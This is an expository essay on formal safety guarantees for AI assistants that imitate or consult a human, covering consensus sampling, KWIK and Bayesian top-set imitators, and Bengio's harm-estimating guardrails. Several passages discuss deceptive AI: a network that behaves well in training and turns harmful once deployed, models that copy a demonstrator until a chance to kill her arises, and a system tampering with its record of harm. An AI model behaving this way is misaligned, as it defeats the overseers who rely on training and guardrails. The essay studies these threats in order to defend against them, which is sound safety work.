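In each round, the method gives answer $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models assign to $y$. If only one model assigns $y$ a high probability, these $s$ probabilities are close to zero and the method almost always rejects $y$.

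For any set $U$ of harmful answers, let $p_{(1)}(U)\le p_{(2)}(U)\le\dots$ be the models' probabilities of giving one, in order. Then

$$P(\text{harmful answer})\;\le\;R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U).$$

The risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, even if an adversary designed the other models and nobody can recognize a harmful answer. For each answer, the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models assign to it sum to no more than those assigned by any fixed group of $s$ models, including the $s$ safest. The risk in one round is therefore at most the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and allowing up to $R$ rounds multiplies it by at most $R$.

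With $s=1$ and $R=1$, the method gives each answer its lowest probability under any model and abstains with whatever probability is left. The top-set imitator follows exactly this rule, with a query in place of abstention. The three models that expect a doctor to ask about pregnancy in 90%, 50% or 10% of cases show how the settings change the result:

| Settings | Asks about pregnancy | Leaves the question out | Abstains |
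|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$, $R=1$ (minimum over the models) | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| $s=2$, $R=1$ | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| $s=2$, $R=3$ | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% |
| $s=3$, $R=1$ (plain average) | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The connection also gives the top-set imitator a guarantee that holds even if the true doctor is not in its model class. At any step, the imitator is at most as likely to take a harmful action on its own as the safest model in the top set at that step.

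But the imitator may have dropped every safe model by then. In the earlier example, it drops model B. There, A has 100 possible replies, B has 101, and only the doctor's reply is on both lists. Consensus sampling never drops a model. With $s=1$, it never sends an unacceptable reply, because every reply except the shared one has zero probability under one of the two models. It produces the shared reply about once in 101 tries, so with $R=500$ it answers 99.3% of the time.

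That example is unusually favorable, because B's risk is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 500. If the safe models each had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any message, $R=20$ would allow a chance of one in 50,000. Over 10,000 messages, the total risk could reach 20%.

How often the method abstains depends on the overlap between safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, which is 12% for $R=20$. In general, the bound requires a majority of the models to be safe. With $s=1$, a single adversarial model can make the method abstain every time by giving zero probability to every answer the others might output, just as one model that disagrees with the rest of a top set can trigger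 repeated queries.

Two models can have very little overlap on long answers, even when their answers mean the same thing. Suppose that on each word, each model has a 10% chance of choosing a word the other would never use. Their overlap on a 100-word reply is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, and note that overlap is more natural when answers are short or tightly specified. A doctor's assistant could therefore use the method more easily to decide whether to renew a prescription than to write the accompanying message.

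Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from an open model, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third was hostile and hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. With $s=2$, consensus sampling returned none for any of 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts at $R=1$ and on none at $R=4$. The hostile source was easy to detect from its probabilities, since it assigned its own image a probability of 1 and everything else zero. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

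Unlike the top-set imitator, the method doesn't learn from the doctor's answers when it abstains and someone asks the doctor, so there is no reason to expect it to abstain less often unless somebody improves the models. It also depends on the models failing in different ways. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts can trick many current language models at once, and several models that learned from the same doctor's messages could likewise share a gap.

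| Approach | Assumption | Promise | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic KWIK | One model is within a known distance $D$ of the person on every input | Every prediction is within a multiple of $D$ | Sometimes exponentially more queries; little use for yes-or-no exceptions |
| Regret with abstention | None about the person, but the learner must see enough right answers | Total cost close to that of the best rule in the list | The best rule may be bad, and any single step can go wrong |
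| Sets of probabilities | At least one model's sets always contain the truth | Average reward close to the best guarantee of any true model | Wide sets guarantee little; the learner must see its rewards; heavy computation |
| Conformal queries | None about the person, but every step has some chance of a check | Long-run miss rate close to a target | Checks never stop, and misses may fall on the worst steps |
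| Consensus sampling | At least $s$ of $k$ models are safe on the input | Risk at most $R$ times the average of the $s$ safest models | Frequent abstention when models overlap little; no learning |

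## Which kind of guarantee matters for safety?

If a single mistake can do irreparable harm, a guarantee has to cover the actual person and the inputs that arrive. Worst-case and prior-weighted bounds can both do this, but a guarantee that holds only on average over possible people doesn't. The choice between the two bounds depends on the model class. A worst-case bound needs a class small enough to search with a realistic number of queries, while a prior-weighted bound allows a huge class, but its strength depends on a prior weight that nobody can measure.

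### The case for worst-case bounds

The usual argument for worst-case bounds is that some harm can't be undone. If an assistant saves ten patients and poisons one, its average looks good, but the poisoned patient is still harmed. This is a strong objection to any guarantee about totals, including the regret bounds of selective sampling, even though those hold on every sequence of inputs. KWIK theory avoids the objection by limiting the error of each prediction. The top-set imitator also avoids it while the true model stays in its top set, because its probability of taking any given action on its own is then never higher than the doctor's. The argument therefore supports guarantees about individual actions, which both worst-case and Bayesian theorems can provide.

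Another argument for worst-case guarantees is that the assistant's own replies and other people's attempts to fool it affect which messages arrive next, so a guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution of messages fails. But the Bayesian query bound for the top-set imitator also holds in every environment, so this argument counts against PAC-style guarantees and not against Bayesian ones as such.

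The two families of guarantees differ mainly in how they treat rare people. In the class of eight doctors, a learner with an average error of 7% was certain to fail with each of the seven exceptional ones. A prior-weighted bound covers such a doctor but allows more errors or queries as her prior weight shrinks, so only a worst-case bound protects her as much as it protects everyone else.

That protection can require many queries. Arbital's entry on reliable prediction argues for KWIK learning but acknowledges that KWIK-learnability is hard to show for anything more complicated than a small finite set of models or a class of linear predictors. Suppose a doctor will answer 5,000 queries in total. If her answers never vary, the enumeration bound covers a class of 5,001 models, enough for every combination of 12 yes-or-no facts about her but not 13. If her answers vary, and the assistant must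 estimate her answer probabilities to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, the KWIK formula allows about seven models, ignoring constants. With the constant from the Bayesian version, 5,000 queries aren't enough for even two models.

Realistic classes are much larger. The simulated travel agent, with only three clients and four features, already needed a class of 531,441 models. For a class of that size and a learner that predicts yes-or-no answers one at a time, the same formula gives about 950 million queries. A designer can shrink the class to stay within a limit on queries, but a smaller class is more likely to leave out the real person, in which case the accuracy guarantee no longer applies.

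### The case for Bayesian bounds

Bayesians can reply that everyone has to judge which possibilities are plausible. Some computable theory of a patient's illness will always predict that the learner's next answer kills him, so a learner that refused to act whenever any such theory predicted death would never act. A KWIK designer solves this by leaving strange theories out of the class. But that is also a judgment about plausibility, and a crude one, since it rules some theories out completely and treats the rest equally.

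Weights also make very rich classes usable, at least in theory. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* considers every computable environment. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as $-L$, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor (the value of a reward one step later, relative to now), the expected number of these handovers is at most

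$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w.$$

With $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w=2^{-100}$, the limit is about 7 million. If the environment took another 100 bits to describe, the limit would only double, whereas the top-set imitator's bound $S$ grows by a factor of $2^{400}$ when the demonstrator takes 100 more bits. The agent sees what its environment does on every step, including those where it acts alone, so it learns like an ordinary Bayesian predictor, whereas the imitator sees the doctor's choice only when it asks.

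The theorem requires $L$ to be at least $2^{K+C}$ to guarantee that the agent won't cause a given bad event before any mentor has. Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and $C$ is an unknown constant. If $K+C$ is 30, the limit on handovers rises to about 7 trillion. The logarithm is therefore multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the complexity of the disaster. The agent also hands over control at random moments to learn from its mentors, avoids harmless novelties along with disasters, and isn't computable.

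A designer still needs to know $w$ to calculate the value of a prior-weighted bound. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says that α has to be set from a guess about $w$.

A committed Bayesian has an answer to this. If the doctor really is a random draw from the prior, the designer doesn't need to know her particular weight. The chance that her model ever leaves the top set is at most $\alpha/w$ and can't exceed 1, so its average over the prior is at most

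$$\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\min\Big(1,\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi)}\Big)=\sum_\pi\min\big(w(\pi),\alpha\big).$$

If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and α is about one in a million ($2^{-20}$), the sum is about 0.002%. But if the real doctor is thirtieth on the list, $\alpha/w$ is about 1,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for her. The sum is low only because the designer's prior gives such a doctor a very low probability.

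### Bayesians who are certain of their own success

Dawid (1982) studied this kind of self-assurance in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which considers a forecaster who gives probabilities for a series of events, such as rain on each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985) restates the theorem as saying that the forecaster's own prior gives calibration a probability of one. Dawid thought that this result had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence.

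The undecided doctor shows how wrong that certainty can be. She phones half her patients at random, but the learner's two models put the probability of a call at 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the learner sees every answer and forecasts with the posterior average. The odds between the models follow a random walk and are near even on a shrinking fraction of days, so the forecast is close to either 1/3 or 2/3 on nearly every day. Since she phones half her patients on both kinds of day, the learner is miscalibrated by about 1/6 almost all the time. It originally gave this outcome a probability of zero.

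A better prior can't fix this in general. Oakes showed that no prior is "self-calibrating", meaning guaranteed to give calibrated forecasts whatever happens. Suppose the doctor reads each forecast of the probability that she will phone, and then phones only when it is below 50%. The forecasts will always be badly wrong. Vovk and Shafer (2005) used von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that a forecaster who randomizes can pass any given set of statistical tests, so a worst-case method can guarantee calibration even though no prior can.

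But calibration alone is a weak form of safety. If the doctor phones 10% of patients in busy weeks and 90% in quiet ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over the year but off by 40 percentage points every week. A forecaster also has to see the outcomes to stay calibrated, and an assistant doesn't see them when it acts alone.

Belot (2013) argues more broadly in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride) that Bayesian theory requires rational agents to be arrogant in a certain way. A Bayesian who tosses a coin forever will almost certainly learn its bias, whatever the bias is, provided that the prior rules out no range of values. If a random process has infinitely many possible outcomes instead of two, typical Bayesians fail to learn the probabilities for typical versions of the process, yet they are just as confident of success as with the coin.

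This confidence rests on a theorem that Belot credits to David Freedman. For any prior, the hypotheses on which the learner would fail have a total prior probability of zero. There may still be a great many such hypotheses. For example, someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time succeeds with exactly one kind of coin and gives every other kind a probability of zero.

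A doctor who writes free text has infinitely many possible replies, so imitating her is more like Belot's hard problem than like predicting coin tosses. The Bayesian imitator's class of candidate doctors has to be one that could be written as a list. In the spaces Belot considers, any such list is "meagre", a topological term for negligibly small, so by this standard the class leaves out nearly every possible doctor. The class could still include the real doctor, because topological size doesn't measure how often a possibility occurs. A designer might argue that real people behave roughly like some program on the list.

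Later papers narrow the charge but don't remove it. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of problems in which Bayesian success is topologically typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it isn't. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely goes away if the number of observations is large but finite. A safety engineer only ever has finitely many observations, but would still have to calculate the chance of success from a prior. According to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), the "modest" probabilities that some philosophers recommend instead can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

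An assistant's confidence isn't evidence that its prior is adequate, so someone has to check its replies against the doctor's, including on messages where it is sure.

### Kosoy and Hubinger on realizability

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger discussed at length, under Cohen's post, what it means to assume that the truth is in the class. Hubinger coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem that training may produce a system with goals of its own. Early in the exchange, Hubinger wrote that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from perfect Bayesian reasoning. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts one network to reduce its errors. It doesn't keep a list of rival models, so it has no equivalent of a top set. Training several networks might provide a substitute, but Hubinger expected them to behave very similarly,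 and another commenter worried that they would make the same mistakes. Cohen agreed about the shared mistakes and said that the result solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Kosoy answered with a proposal for training a network to be cautious. The network practices in simulated worlds drawn at random from a simplicity prior. A query earns a reward of zero, and a prediction earns

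$$1-(1-\delta)\max_i\frac{p_i+\varepsilon}{q_i+\varepsilon},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of outcome $i$, $q_i$ is the true one, and the designer chooses δ and ε. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, which is slightly better than asking. Giving a 5% probability to something that never happens costs at least 4.4. The network should therefore learn to predict only when it is sure that it isn't overestimating the chance of any outcome. Kosoy thought that this formula was probably not quite right but that something like it might work.

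Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could behave perfectly during training and turn harmful once it noticed it was in the real world. Kosoy replied that it couldn't notice, because under realizability the real world is another draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought no competitive system could achieve this, since a network that reads text from the internet can work out the date and much else. Besides, a correct model in the prior hardly helps if training finds a deceptive one first.

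Kosoy then distinguished two meanings of "realizability". For uniform, or worst-case, bounds, it means only that the truth is in the class. In a Bayesian setting, it means that the bounds scale with the prior probability of the truth, so one can in effect pretend the truth was drawn from the prior. Hubinger accepted that, on this definition, the difficulty lay in realizability, but he seriously questioned whether the assumption could apply in practice.

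The difference matters a great deal for Kosoy's proposal. Suppose a network gets through 3,000 simulated worlds, drawn independently from the prior, without a catastrophe. Its failure rate, averaged over the prior, is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence. To bound the failure rate in one particular world, the designer has to divide this bound by that world's prior weight. If the weight is 0.001, the result is 100%, which rules nothing out. "Pretending that the truth was drawn from the prior" is therefore harmless if the true world has substantial weight, but it gives no useful guarantee if that world is improbable.

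Hubinger's original worry also applies to worst-case theorems. A proof about the enumeration algorithm covers a program that actually keeps every model that fits the answers, but not a neural network trained to say "I don't know".

### A guardrail that listens to the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their oracle estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, rather than imitating anyone, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, whose theories all fit the data equally well. A vote may overrule the member who is right, but the most pessimistic member's estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's estimate.

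The top set decides who gets a seat. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $w$ its prior weight, and $x$ the situation and proposed action. If $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every $x$,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\text{top set}}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau).$$

Suppose three theories of a drug have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and estimate the risk of a certain prescription at 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the prescription if it used the weighted average, which is about 0.3%. With α = 0.005, all three theories are in the top set, and the guardrail blocks the prescription because the highest estimate is 20%. With α = 0.02, the third theory drops out, the highest remaining estimate is 0.5%, and the guardrail allows the prescription. For a 95% guarantee, α = 0.005 is low enough only if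 the true theory had a prior weight above 0.1.

A simpler version of the bound does not use a top set. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of the harm, takes the largest product and divides by $\delta w$. If $w$ is 0.1 and δ is 5%, this gives 40% for the same prescription, twice the top set's estimate. With a smaller $w$, the bound can easily exceed 100%.

The bounds also depend on what is assumed about the inputs. If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the true theory's posterior weight goes to one. After some point, the guardrail can rely on the single theory with the largest product of weight and harm, with no need for α, though the theorem doesn't establish when that point comes. Without the assumption, the true theory may never dominate, and the designer knows only that its weight is unlikely to fall below $\delta w$.

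In the experiment where too high a reward set off an explosion, even a guardrail that knew the true theory often allowed an explosion when its limit was a 10% risk per action. An episode allowed up to 25 actions, which carry a total risk of 93% if each is at that limit. Keeping the total at 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. With a large α, the guardrail based on the theorem still overestimated the risk of most actions, but mainly the safer ones. It usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%, so a good overall record can hide failures on the most dangerous actions.

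Bengio and colleagues also consider a system that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. The data can't distinguish them until the record first goes wrong, and after that the data favor the second theory. A small enough α is likely to keep both in the top set until then, so if the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. They leave open how to keep such a guardrail from being far too cautious and how to correct for the errors of a neural network that only approximates the posterior.

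### When a neural network stands in for the posterior

Later work addresses that last problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues analyze how one might train it. A network learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. The dataset presents most text as a record of what somebody said, not as fact, and training never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions on the world. When the network is in use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

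The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one that raises the odds of harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. It sorts networks into bands according to how closely they match the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the networks are random, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

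$$P(\text{the network is dangerous})\;\le\;C\,R.$$

This follows because the share of dangerous networks in each band is at most $CR$, so the share across all bands is too. If $R$ were one in ten billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in ten million.

The result depends on $R$ and $C$, and the authors say that nobody can directly compute either in practice. They expect $R$ to be tiny because the disasters they consider require many coordinated errors. If a disaster needed 40 particular errors, and each had an independent 50% chance, only about one network in a trillion would make them all. But a single blind spot could cause all 40 at once, so the argument is much weaker if errors have common causes. A search for dangerous networks could refute a low estimate of $R$ by finding many in one band, but it couldn't confirm the estimate. The authors expect $C$ to be small because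 training contains no signal that favors harmful outcomes.

This theorem addresses Hubinger's worry more directly than Cohen's does, because it covers networks that haven't reached the posterior. But "dangerous" here means dangerous according to the posterior, not the truth, so a network that recommends a deadly drug combination can count as safe if the data make the combination look harmless. Bengio and colleagues treat the adequacy of the posterior as a separate question. The 2024 proposition does compare the guardrail with the truth, but only for a designer who knows a lower limit on $w$.

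The paper's wider safety argument, though not the theorem, also depends on the assumption that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment's risk within its limit. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and the increases added up, the odds would grow by a factor of about 150, for example from one in a million to about one in 6,700.

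### What a safety argument would have to state

A company that wanted to rely on one of these theorems for a doctor's assistant would have to state at least the following:

| Subject | For a KWIK learner | For a top-set imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Which models it contains, and why one of them matches the doctor | The same, with a positive weight for every model |
| Weight | None needed if the doctor is in the class | A lower limit on the doctor's prior weight, and an α far below it |
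| Inputs | Any order, but the right answer (or its probability) depends only on the input | Any environment, but for claims about whole histories, nobody may respond differently depending on who acted |
| Queries | A fixed total, which could all come in one week | A share that falls to zero, with no fixed total |

Leaving out any of these can make the argument worthless. One commenter on Cohen's post gives an example of a badly chosen α. In it, ten billion models have equal weight, and all but one copy the demonstrator until a chance to kill her arises. With α at one in 10,000, the top set has room for only 10,000 of the tied models, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. The imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator without asking. Every later query gets no response, which eliminates the models that predicted one, so the imitator ends up predicting the dead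 demonstrator perfectly. An α below one in ten billion would have kept the true model in the set and triggered a query in time.

The query budget needs as much care as α. If a doctor can answer 50 queries a day, a lifetime cap of 1,023 doesn't help on a day when 200 unfamiliar messages arrive. The company also has to specify what the assistant does when the doctor is unavailable or the budget runs out. If the assistant starts acting on its best guess, neither theorem applies, so it has to leave those messages for a human, even if they have to wait.

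Finally, the argument should include the chance that its own assumptions are false. Suppose the designers are 90% sure that the class contains the doctor with a weight of at least 0.001, and they set α to one in a million. The true model then leaves the top set with probability at most 0.1%. If the doctor's own chance of prescribing a lethal dose is at most one in a million per message, the imitator adds at most 2% to the risk over 10,000 messages. These add up to about 12%, of which 10 points come from doubt about the class and the weight. Making α a thousand times smaller would remove only a tenth of a point and cause more queries, while better evidence that the class contains someone like this doctor could reduce the total by far more.
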